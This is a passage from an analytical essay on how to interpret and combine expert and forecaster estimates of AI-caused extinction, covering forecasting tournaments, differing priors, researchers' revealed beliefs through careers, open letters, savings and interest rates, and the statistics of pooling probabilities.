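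Karger and colleagues favour a different failure of rationality as the explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when a question won't be settled soon enough to prove them wrong. But their evidence is mostly about the people who were most worried about AI. Confirmation bias explains less well why the superforecasters wouldn't change their minds, since they earned that title partly by changing their minds when they should.

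Changing one's mind is uncommon even among scientists who set up such projects themselves. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with a rival reported some change in belief on either side, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new studies together, whereas the participants in the AI project had mostly the same arguments as before. The organisers had also picked those participants because they disagreed strongly. People who have heard the case against their view many times and still hold it are probably harder to persuade than average.

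### Different starting points

The assumption of identical priors fails most clearly. The sceptics in 2023 started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened the last time a more intelligent species appeared. Humans spread across the world, and large mammals died out on most continents. The concerned participants also gave weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

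A Bayesian multiplies the odds of a claim, *p*/(1 − *p*), by a number that measures how strongly new evidence supports it. If the sceptics start at 0.1%, their odds are 1 to 999, and if the concerned group starts at 25%, its odds are 1 to 3. Suppose both sides see evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, which is about the weight the sceptics gave to a "yes" on the METR question. The sceptics go up to 1% and the concerned group to 77%. Both sides have reacted correctly and in the same way, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. The sceptics would need two or three independent pieces of evidence that strong just to reach the concerned group's starting point.

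The tournament offers some support for this explanation, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. A general belief that civilisation is fragile would raise all three estimates, whereas special knowledge of AI wouldn't make anyone more worried about nuclear weapons. But the pattern could also arise because some people write 1% to mean "very unlikely" and others write 0.001%. This habit alone would make a person's answers high or low on every risk.

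Common knowledge was also incomplete. Participants could see each other's forecasts, but they couldn't be sure that everyone was honest or rational, and some misjudged how worried the others were. Still, the sceptics in 2023 knew that their opponents put the risk at around 25%, and had spent weeks learning why. I doubt knowing one another's numbers more clearly would have made much difference.

None of this shows whose starting point was right. Experience could eventually show it, but so far the Forecasting Research Institute has found the tournament's two groups about equally accurate. The theorem also doesn't settle how far someone should shift their view when an opponent has a different prior, which is a question about deference.

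### Who was in the room

Recruitment probably helps explain why the gap was so wide. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for participants, appeared on an online forum for effective altruists, many of whom already worried about extinction. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI specialists in the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, but the experts on the institute's standing panel, whom it recruited separately, gave 5% in 2026 for an event of the same size. The comparison is rough because the two surveys were four years apart, but if the standing panel is more representative of the profession, more than half of the tournament's gap on that question came from which experts took part.

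A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that personality might also help explain the disagreement. Superforecasters often enter forecasting tournaments, but it is unusual for an expert to spend months of evenings debating existential risk with strangers, and those who do may be more open to strange ideas. In 2023, the sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, so they may have been more conscientious, though nobody has given either group a personality test.

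Unrepresentative recruitment can't explain why the participants failed to persuade each other, but it does mean that the make-up of the groups called "the experts" and "the superforecasters" depends partly on how the organisers recruited them.

### Disagreement inside each group

Estimates also varied within each group, by far more than the factor of eight between the two medians. The tournament's data include 88 superforecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. The highest was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones.

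A range depends on the most extreme estimates, so it exaggerates the typical disagreement. But the groups would still overlap heavily if the spread were much narrower. Suppose each group's estimates followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them within a factor of ten of the group's median. A randomly chosen superforecaster would then be more worried than a randomly chosen AI expert about a quarter of the time.

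Some subgroups of experts differed from their colleagues by more than experts differed from superforecasters. Hadshar reports that the fifth of AI experts who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100. That is about a twelfth of the 3% for AI experts overall and lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%. There were only five people in this subgroup, and they may not have had any special insight. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone with a low estimate would predict the superforecasters' answers well, since most of those were low too.

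This also counts against group loyalty as the main explanation. If people had been defending their side's position, their forecasts should have been close together, yet superforecasters who had spent months on the same teams still differed by many orders of magnitude. Even people with similar forecasts could have different disasters in mind. The institute found that people on the same side in 2023 disagreed about which dangers from AI were most likely.

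The 15 specialists in long-run risks in general came closest to a shared view, though their estimates of the risk from AI by 2100 still differed by a factor of between 10 and 100. They had probably thought about extinction more than anyone else in the tournament. But they had also read much of the same literature and chosen the same unusual career, so it's hard to know how much weight their agreement deserves. Even their estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2030 differed by many orders of magnitude.

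## What researchers' decisions and recommendations reveal

A revealed belief is a credence that an observer infers from someone's choices, assuming that the person acts on what they believe. Economists infer preferences from purchases in much the same way. Researchers' conduct may seem to be better evidence of their beliefs than their survey answers, because resigning from a well-paid job is a much greater sacrifice than writing "10%" on a questionnaire.

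But a choice depends on more than credence. Suppose a researcher is thinking of switching to work on preventing human extinction. On a simple view, she should switch if

*p* × *s* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is her credence that extinction will otherwise happen, *s* is the share of that risk her work would remove, *V* is the value she puts on avoiding extinction, and *C* is what switching would cost her. An observer sees only whether she switches. Here are four imaginary researchers who measure everything in lives and count only the 8 billion people now alive.

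| Researcher | Credence | Share of risk removed | Expected lives saved | Would switch to save | Switches? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| Owen | 10% | 1 in 1 billion | 0.8 | 50 | No |
| Lena | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 80 | 500 | No |
| Karl | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 80 | 50 | Yes |

Ruth, Owen and Lena agree about the danger, but Owen doubts that he could help and Lena is more attached to her present work. Karl gives the danger a tenth of the probability that Ruth does, but he makes the same choice as her because he expects to remove ten times as large a share of the risk.

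Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much existential risk would be worth accepting in return for faster growth, and the answers are "extremely sensitive" to how risk-averse people are. So an observer can't infer the probabilities someone believes from the gambles they accept without knowing how risk-averse they are.

### A proposal to measure the parts separately

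*What prevents researchers from prioritising x-risk?*, a 2020 post on an online forum for effective altruists, proposed a field experiment that might separate these quantities. Researchers would first estimate existential risks and small everyday risks, such as a random person's chance of being struck by lightning that day. The everyday estimates would help the organisers interpret answers from people who are careless with low numbers. The researchers would then say how many lives saved for certain would be as good as a 1% reduction in existential risk next year.

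A survey posing that trade-off would need to specify whether "1%" means one percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk. If it means one percentage point, a respondent who cares only about people now alive should answer 80 million, and an answer of 10 billion would suggest that she also counts future generations. If it means a hundredth of the existing risk, her answer depends on her estimate of that risk as well as her values. Someone who cares only about people now alive and puts the yearly risk at 0.1% should answer 80,000.

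Next, the organisers would measure how much researchers would pay for evidence and support, such as published risk estimates and suggestions for redirecting their work. They would then provide both, repeat the survey immediately and again some years later, and track what the researchers did, such as how many articles they wrote about existential risk and how much they gave to relevant charities.

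A survey can show that a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and works on something else, but it can't easily show why. In this experiment, if people's estimates rose after they saw the evidence and their publications and donations followed, their earlier beliefs had probably been the obstacle. If the estimates rose and nothing else changed, the obstacle was more likely their values, their funding or not knowing how to help. To tell these apart, the organisers would have to give the risk estimates to some people and the practical suggestions to others, because a package containing both could change *p* and *s* at once.

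One reader of the proposal worried about anchoring, since researchers might move towards the numbers they were shown instead of forming their own views. The same reader questioned paying participants for estimates close to expert opinion, since they might give high numbers because they expect specialists in existential risk to do so. Willingness to pay for the information is also ambiguous, because a researcher who declines it may think the risk is negligible or may already know the literature.

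Field's reading test carried out a small part of this plan, but he measured only survey answers. An experiment in Malawi comes closer, though it was unrelated to extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes how researchers there corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people then invested more in farming and livestock. So new information about survival can change what people do, at least when the right response is obvious. An AI researcher who becomes convinced that extinction is likely may have no such obvious response.

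### Choosing a topic and leaving a laboratory

Choosing to work on a risk suggests that a researcher believes in it, but career choices can have more than one explanation. Chivers recalls that Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published an influential paper on AI safety together in 2016. Christiano still warns about loss of control, while Amodei went on to help found Anthropic, which builds the kind of system he considers dangerous. That decision doesn't show that Amodei stopped believing in the danger, since his published estimates of it start at 10%. He may think the world is safer with a cautious company at the frontier, or he may want the company to succeed for ordinary reasons.

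Less famous researchers' choices of topic have more mundane rival explanations, such as their training, a supervisor's suggestion or the available funding. Only 9% of Field's respondents worked on AI safety, though most thought catastrophic risks deserved researchers' concern. Some of the others may, like Owen, be worried but have nothing obvious to contribute.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was a greater sacrifice, which makes his public warning harder to dismiss as marketing. But Evan Hubinger stayed at the company despite estimating the risk at more than 10%, so whether researchers leave or stay doesn't reliably show how high they think the risk is. Hubinger may believe he can do more good from inside.

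People may also resign so they can speak publicly. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former staff said in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Two employees could think an existential catastrophe equally likely, and the one who cared more about warning the public would resign.

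### Signing "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Its signatories say there is a real risk that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

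*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from launch day, which has 1,134 signatories. The programmer Willison (2026) reports that there were 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Amodei also signed.

The 1,324 signatories asked only for the ability to slow AI down, so signing doesn't show that they expect a disaster. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, overstated the request when it reported that they had "begged" the government to slow AI down. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 1% could reasonably want such tools. Information Age quotes three signatories' reasons, including a warning from Meta AI's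 chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, of "unprecedented social and safety risks", but none of the three gives a probability or mentions extinction.

Employees also had other reasons to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so their staff risked little by signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. A company might also welcome rules that bind its competitors. On launch day, 267 of the signatures, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Those people can't have been trying to impress anyone in public, though they may have been following their colleagues.

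An action can be much stronger evidence of a person's beliefs when it requires more sacrifice, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 90% of employees who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more would sign a statement, and so would 60% of the rest. An observer who initially thought an employee equally likely to be in either group should become only 60% confident that the employee was in the worried group after seeing the signature. Now suppose 2% of the worried employees would resign in public, compared with 0.1% of the others. A public resignation would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 95%.

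The signatories' employers, meanwhile, went on developing AI. A company that does this while asking for a general slowdown may be hypocritical, and a sceptic might trust its conduct more than the statement, but one would expect the same conduct from a company that believed every word of the statement. The signatories acknowledge that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses its position and the danger remains, so *s* is close to zero. If all of them slow down together, *s* could be large.

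Researchers would reveal more about their beliefs by signing a stronger demand. According to the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people have signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. An AI company employee who signed that letter would be asking the government to forbid what their employer is trying to do.

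### Saving for retirement

People who say AI may kill everyone are often asked why they still pay into a pension. Suppose a 40-year-old researcher believes there is a 10% chance of extinction in each decade. On that estimate, humanity has about a 77% chance (0.9^2.5) of surviving until she is 65, so extinction risk takes about 23% off the expected value of money she saves for that age. She might save somewhat less than her neighbours, but she would be foolish to stop saving.

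Someone with a much higher credence might still save because her employer enrolled her automatically, or because she is planning for the futures in which she will need the money. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) considers households that have another reason to save, which is to build up wealth before the transformative AI they expect arrives. A researcher who saves nothing may be doing so because she expects abundance rather than death.

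Bad news about survival changes behaviour when it is specific enough. Chow and colleagues cite a study of Huntington's disease, in which people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on shared dangers is much weaker. In an online post, the same economists wrote that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but their later paper mostly associates such fear with higher saving. The Cold War studies can't support either conclusion until someone resolves that contradiction.

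### What interest rates would show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if many people saved less because they expected extinction, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. They proposed using long-term interest rates as an outside view on AI.

Take someone deciding whether to lend money for a year. She wants compensation for waiting (ρ), for the chance that nobody will be alive to be repaid (δ, the yearly extinction hazard), and for the fact that money will matter less to her if she is richer by then. The last amount is the growth rate of consumption, *g*, multiplied by γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. She is indifferent about lending when

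1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^γ / (1 − δ),

where *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. When all these numbers are small, this is roughly

*r* ≈ ρ + δ + γ*g*.

A 10% risk of extinction over ten years implies an annual risk, δ, of about 1.05%, since (1 − δ)¹⁰ = 0.9. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, this risk would raise the ten-year interest rate from about 3% to about 4%.

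A change of one percentage point in real interest rates is large for a bond trader but hard to attribute to a cause. The 30-year US real rate rose by two points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%, and Chow and colleagues put that down mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy. Most surveyed estimates of extinction risk imply a rise too small to detect, since a 5% risk spread evenly up to 2100 adds only about 0.07 points.

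Growth has a much bigger effect. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the same formula would give an interest rate of 31%. Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has a 2–4% chance of arriving each year and a 15% chance of killing everyone if it does. The model's 30-year rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. Raising the chance that the AI would be deadly from 0% to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Interest rates could therefore help show whether investors expect transformative AI, but would be of little use for judging whether they expect to survive it. In Andrews and Farboodi's model (*Pricing Transformative AI*, 2025), "doom" and "bliss" have identical effects on asset prices because money is useless after either.

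Real interest rates had never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues used. They concluded that investors thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely, and that anyone who disagreed could bet on rates rising. They report that Christiano had done so by betting against 30-year government bonds. His bet is consistent with his warnings, but it would also pay off in a boom, and he could collect only while markets still worked. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

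A commenter on the post raised the most basic objection, that a price can only reflect what traders think about. The commenter guessed that trading firms' internal messages contain nothing about AI timelines and interest rates, and that the few traders who do think about them control too little money to move prices. Others replied that AI was already widely known, and that traders have a strong incentive to look for important probabilities they are ignoring. Chow and colleagues estimated that $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone.

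That incentive is weaker than it looks. Another commenter pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street, some of whose staff read about these ideas, doesn't make bets on interest rates that last for years. An employee who wanted to make one would have to leave, raise hundreds of millions of dollars, and then need other investors to agree before the money ran out or the world ended. So low interest rates are decent evidence that few large investors are acting on a belief in imminent transformative AI, but poor evidence that large investors have considered extinction and dismissed it.

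Economists also disagree about which way rates should move. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his model, where households differ, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If he is right, investors could expect AI to raise growth sharply even when rates are low.

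The best data so far fit the simple theory poorly. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, the falls imply that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by 0.098 points.

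I doubt that extreme outcomes explain much of this. Thirty reductions of 0.098 points add up to about 2.9 points, so unless investors' fears or hopes recovered between releases, they must have started out giving extreme outcomes a yearly chance of at least 2.9%. That is more than the entire 30-year real rate at the end of 2022. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible explanations, such as AI enriching people who save a lot, or making government debt safer by improving public finances. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields moved in opposite directions depending on whether developers released a model openly, which is a further puzzle. Investors do seem to react to AI news, but nobody can yet infer a probability of extinction from their reactions.

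### What researchers recommend

One can also ask researchers what should be done, rather than infer their beliefs from their conduct. In late 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities sent a survey on intermediate goals in AI governance to 229 people it considered knowledgeable, and 107 responded. The survey asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was. Asking the same people both questions lets us check how far their recommendations depend on their probability estimates.

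In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build general AI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50 proposed practices, and 98% agreed with several of these, including risk assessments before release and audits by outsiders.

People can agree almost unanimously on precautions while disagreeing about the risk. As with the $10 billion safety rule, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 20% can both support a cheap audit, and would disagree only about a much more expensive measure. The Decoder similarly notes that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" don't agree with one another.

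Researchers disagree much more about how quickly to develop AI. Field asked his respondents when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Group | As fast as possible | Soon, but not as fast as possible | Eventually, but not soon | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All respondents | 23% | 28% | 42% | 7% |
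| Academics | 23% | 28% | 40% | 9% |
| Industry | 36% | 29% | 29% | 7% |

Three quarters of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", though there were only about ten of them. Overall, 51% wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible, and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 28% held both views (51 + 77 − 100). Someone could consistently hold both if they think that the benefits justify the risk or that researchers can deal with it in time.

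Some of the division comes from different beliefs about facts. Respondents rated their agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI on a five-point scale. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. Evidence about whether off switches work might reduce the disagreement between these groups.

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether to pause AI development. Suppose two researchers both believe that a one-year pause would lower the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, but would also lead to 30 million deaths by delaying medical advances. One counts only the 8 billion people now alive. She expects the pause to save 16 million lives, fewer than would be lost, so she opposes it. The other also counts 100 billion people who might live later. He expects it to save about 216 million lives, so he supports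 it. If a survey asked only whether AI development should slow, their answers would look like a disagreement about AI, although they differ only in whose lives they count.

Organisers could avoid this by asking three questions instead of one: how likely the disaster is, how much the policy would reduce that likelihood, and how likely the disaster would have to be before the respondent supported the policy. The two researchers would agree on the first two questions and disagree on the third. A reader could then use what they know about the risk and the policy without also adopting their view of how much future generations matter.

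## Combining many estimates into one

The argument's third premise is that experts' answers can be combined into one figure. Anyone can take an average, but there are several kinds of average, and they can differ enormously when the probabilities are small.

Suppose five experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Pooling means combining such answers into one probability, and the most familiar ways to do it are the median and the arithmetic mean. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, which is 13.2%.

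Another rule uses odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). To find the geometric mean of *n* people's odds, multiply them together and take the *n*th root:

*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The pooled probability is then *O*/(1 + *O*). For the five experts, *O* is about 0.036, which gives 3.5%. Averaging the experts' log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) and converting the average back to a probability gives the same answer.

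Extremising means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the pooled probability away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%. With a power of 1.5, the five experts' pooled odds fall from 0.036 to about 0.007, a probability of about 0.7%.

The highest of these four results is almost 20 times the lowest, even though all four combine the same experts' answers. The choice of method matters much less when the answers are close together. Luisa Rodriguez averaged four estimates of the chance of a nuclear war in a given year: 0.39%, 0.40%, 1.40% and 2.21%. Their mean is 1.1%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives about 0.8%.

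### How far one answer can pull the rest

Of the 13.2 percentage points in the five experts' mean, 10 come from the expert who said 50%. The geometric mean is less sensitive to that expert but very sensitive to the one who said 0.1%. Here is what happens when one answer changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
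| The 50% expert drops out | 4.0% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a billion | 13.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% becomes zero | 13.2% | 5% | 0% |

The geometric method fails if any expert answers exactly 0% or 100%. A single zero makes the pooled probability zero whatever the other experts said, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, and a single 100% makes it 100%. If one expert says zero and another says 100%, the pooled probability is undefined.

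This problem arises in practice because some participants in the 2022 tournament answered zero. An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but the table shows that using one in a billion instead of one in a million changes the result by a factor of four. Many people who write such numbers probably just mean "very unlikely", as the experiments with odds and percentages showed.

Whether it is worse for a combined estimate to be swayed by the highest answer or the lowest depends on why the experts disagree. They might all hold roughly the same belief but make errors when they turn it into a number. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. Someone whose view is 1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by less than one. If half a panel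 says 0.1% and the other half says 10% when the best estimate is 1%, the mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives almost exactly 1%.

Alternatively, one expert might be right and the others wrong, with no way to tell which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for this case. If a reader gives each of the five experts a one-in-five chance of having the right probability, the ordinary rules of probability imply an estimate of 13.2%. Most of that figure comes from the expert who said 50%, because the danger is very large if that expert is right.

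A commenter on the essay replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, so anyone who trusted it would buy tickets. Another commenter answered with an example in which ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine work out how rare a sequence of that length should be and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same in both examples, so no formula that uses only the estimates can give the right answer in both.

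### Properties of the rules

Statisticians have tried to choose between pooling rules by asking how a sensible rule should behave, for example when everyone learns something new. Suppose the five experts all agree that some new evidence is ten times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. They could update their own estimates and then pool them, or pool first and then update the pooled figure. A rule is "externally Bayesian" if both orders give the same answer. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, credits Madansky with first studying this property in 1964.

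The geometric mean of odds passes the test. Multiplying everyone's odds by ten multiplies their geometric mean by ten, so the result is 26% whether one pools or updates first. The arithmetic mean fails because pooling first gives 60% and updating first gives 38%.

Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, only geometric pooling has this property. Experts' weights can differ, but they must add up to 1. Extremising with a power of 1.5 makes them add up to 1.5, so it lacks the property. For the five experts, extremising before the update gives 6% and extremising after it gives 18%, because extremising after the update also magnifies the new evidence, which every expert had already taken fully into account.

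A good rule may not need to pass this test, however, because new evidence can also show which experts deserve more trust. Suppose the evidence was certain to appear if extinction was coming and had a 10% chance of appearing otherwise. The expert who said 50% would have given it a 55% chance of appearing, and the expert who said 0.1% would have given it about 10%. If a reader weights each expert's updated estimate by the chance that expert gave the evidence, the arithmetic mean is 60%, the same as when the reader pools first. The mean is therefore consistent if the reader gives more weight to the experts who predicted the evidence better.

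The other test is whether the pooled probabilities still add up when outcomes are merged. The pooled probabilities of extinction from AI and extinction from other causes should sum to the pooled probability of extinction from any cause. Suppose the experts who said 0.1%, 5% and 50% attribute a tenth of their figure to AI, and the other two attribute nine tenths of theirs to it.

| Outcome | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
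| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Extinction from other causes | 10.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Sum of the two | 13.2% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Extinction from any cause, pooled directly | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |

Only the mean gives probabilities that add up. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggested rescaling the geometric results so that the probabilities of all outcomes total 100%. But if the organisers pool all three outcomes (AI, other causes and survival) geometrically and rescale, the two kinds of extinction total 2.2%, still well short of 3.5%. The essay's author replied that the pooled probability of an event then depends on which other questions the organisers asked. That should concern anyone running a survey, because splitting extinction into more causes would tend to make it look less likely.

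| Rule | Same result if experts pool before or after shared evidence | Merged outcomes add up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | No, unless the weights change | Yes |
| Median | Yes, for one yes-or-no question and an odd number of experts | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | Yes | No |
| Extremised geometric mean | No | No |

Genest showed that the only way to pass both tests is to copy one expert and ignore everyone else. Copying the 5% expert, for instance, passes both but defeats the purpose of asking five people. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the many rules that statisticians had proposed by then, and anyone choosing among them has to give up some desirable property.

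The choice of rule for combining estimates is also linked to how forecasts are scored. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%, and a forecaster could copy one of them at random. Under the Brier score, reporting their mean of 30% instead lowers the expected penalty by 0.04, whether or not the event happens. Under the logarithmic score, reporting the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 25%, lowers it by about 0.11 in both cases. Under each score, no other report guarantees as large an improvement. Changing an estimate from 1% to 0.01% hardly affects the Brier score or the mean, so people who think that difference is important have a reason to prefer the logarithmic score and the geometric mean.

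### What happened on questions with answers

Clemen (1989) reviewed the literature in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complicated ones. This supports pooling estimates in general but doesn't show which simple method to use.

The best-known evidence on extremising comes from the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 questions about world events. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median, and extremising improved it further. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion of the results, the best power lay between 1.16 and 3.92. Applied to the five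 experts' estimates, the lowest power gives about 2% and the highest about 1 in 470,000.

Baron and colleagues looked at 80 two-option questions from the same tournament's first year and split the forecasters by their self-rated expertise on each question. They found the power that gave the lowest (best) Brier score.

| Forecasts pooled | Best power | Score before extremising | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
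| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Non-experts, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Non-experts, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These improvements are large but somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose each power after seeing the outcomes. The mean needed a higher power than the median, as expected if errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean towards 50%. Experts' forecasts needed less extremising than non-experts', presumably because experts thought they were missing less information. Baron and colleagues also mention later data in which the best power was below 1, probably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

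Metaculus provides a larger test. These are the Brier scores of four rules on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions:

| Rule | Recent forecasts count more | All forecasts count equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Geometric mean, extremised (power about 1.5) | 0.111 | 0.126 |

The geometric mean again performed best, and extremising helped a little. But giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule by more than switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean did. The formula apparently matters less than who is answering and how up to date their answers are.

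The gain from extremising also depends on the power chosen and on how underconfident the forecasters are. The power of about 1.5 was close to the best that could have been chosen in hindsight. An earlier trial on 847 of the platform's questions used 2.5, which slightly improved the Brier score but made the logarithmic score worse. By the platform's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and only 4% afterwards. Extremising corrects underconfidence, so it had less to correct as the forecasters improved. In one comparison, it made almost no difference over the latest 200 or so questions.

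About 36% of the 899 questions resolved as "yes", whereas nobody knows whether the probability of extinction is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million. The record shows that geometric pooling works well on ordinary questions about subjects such as politics and technology, but it can't show how any of these rules performs when answers range over many orders of magnitude.

### Different evidence and shared evidence

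Extremising can produce an estimate more confident than that of anyone on the panel, and this is sometimes correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example, though it favours the mean as a rule of thumb. Two experts start out thinking an event is 50% likely. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that favours "no" by three to one, and so lowers their estimate to 25%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the ratios to get nine to one against, a probability of 10%. Averaging the two experts' estimates gives 25%, as if there were only one piece of evidence.

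If both experts had read the same report, they would have only one piece of evidence, and 25% would be right. If experts have even starting odds and entirely separate evidence, the correct power equals the number of experts, so it is 2 for two experts and 5 for five. If they all share the same evidence, it is 1. The power is therefore roughly the number of independent bodies of evidence the panel has. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016) similarly distinguishes geometric pooling, for people with shared information, from "multiplicative" pooling, which multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them, for people with private information.

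Baron and colleagues describe the same effect from the forecaster's point of view. Someone who knows she has seen only part of the evidence sensibly moves her estimate towards 50%. If everyone on a panel does this after seeing different parts of the evidence, the panel as a whole has less reason for caution than any of its members. Satopää and Ungar (2015) go further in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, arguing that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal because it isn't consistent with any set of information about the outcome.

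People who study extinction share a great deal of evidence. Researchers on AI risk have mostly read the same arguments and test results, and participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects spent weeks explaining their reasons to one another. That leaves little of the private evidence that would justify extremising. Some people do have private evidence, such as a company's staff who know about an unreleased model, but it probably isn't the main reason one person says 0.1% and another says 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) finds that shared information weakens the case for extremising and can even make it right to do the opposite.

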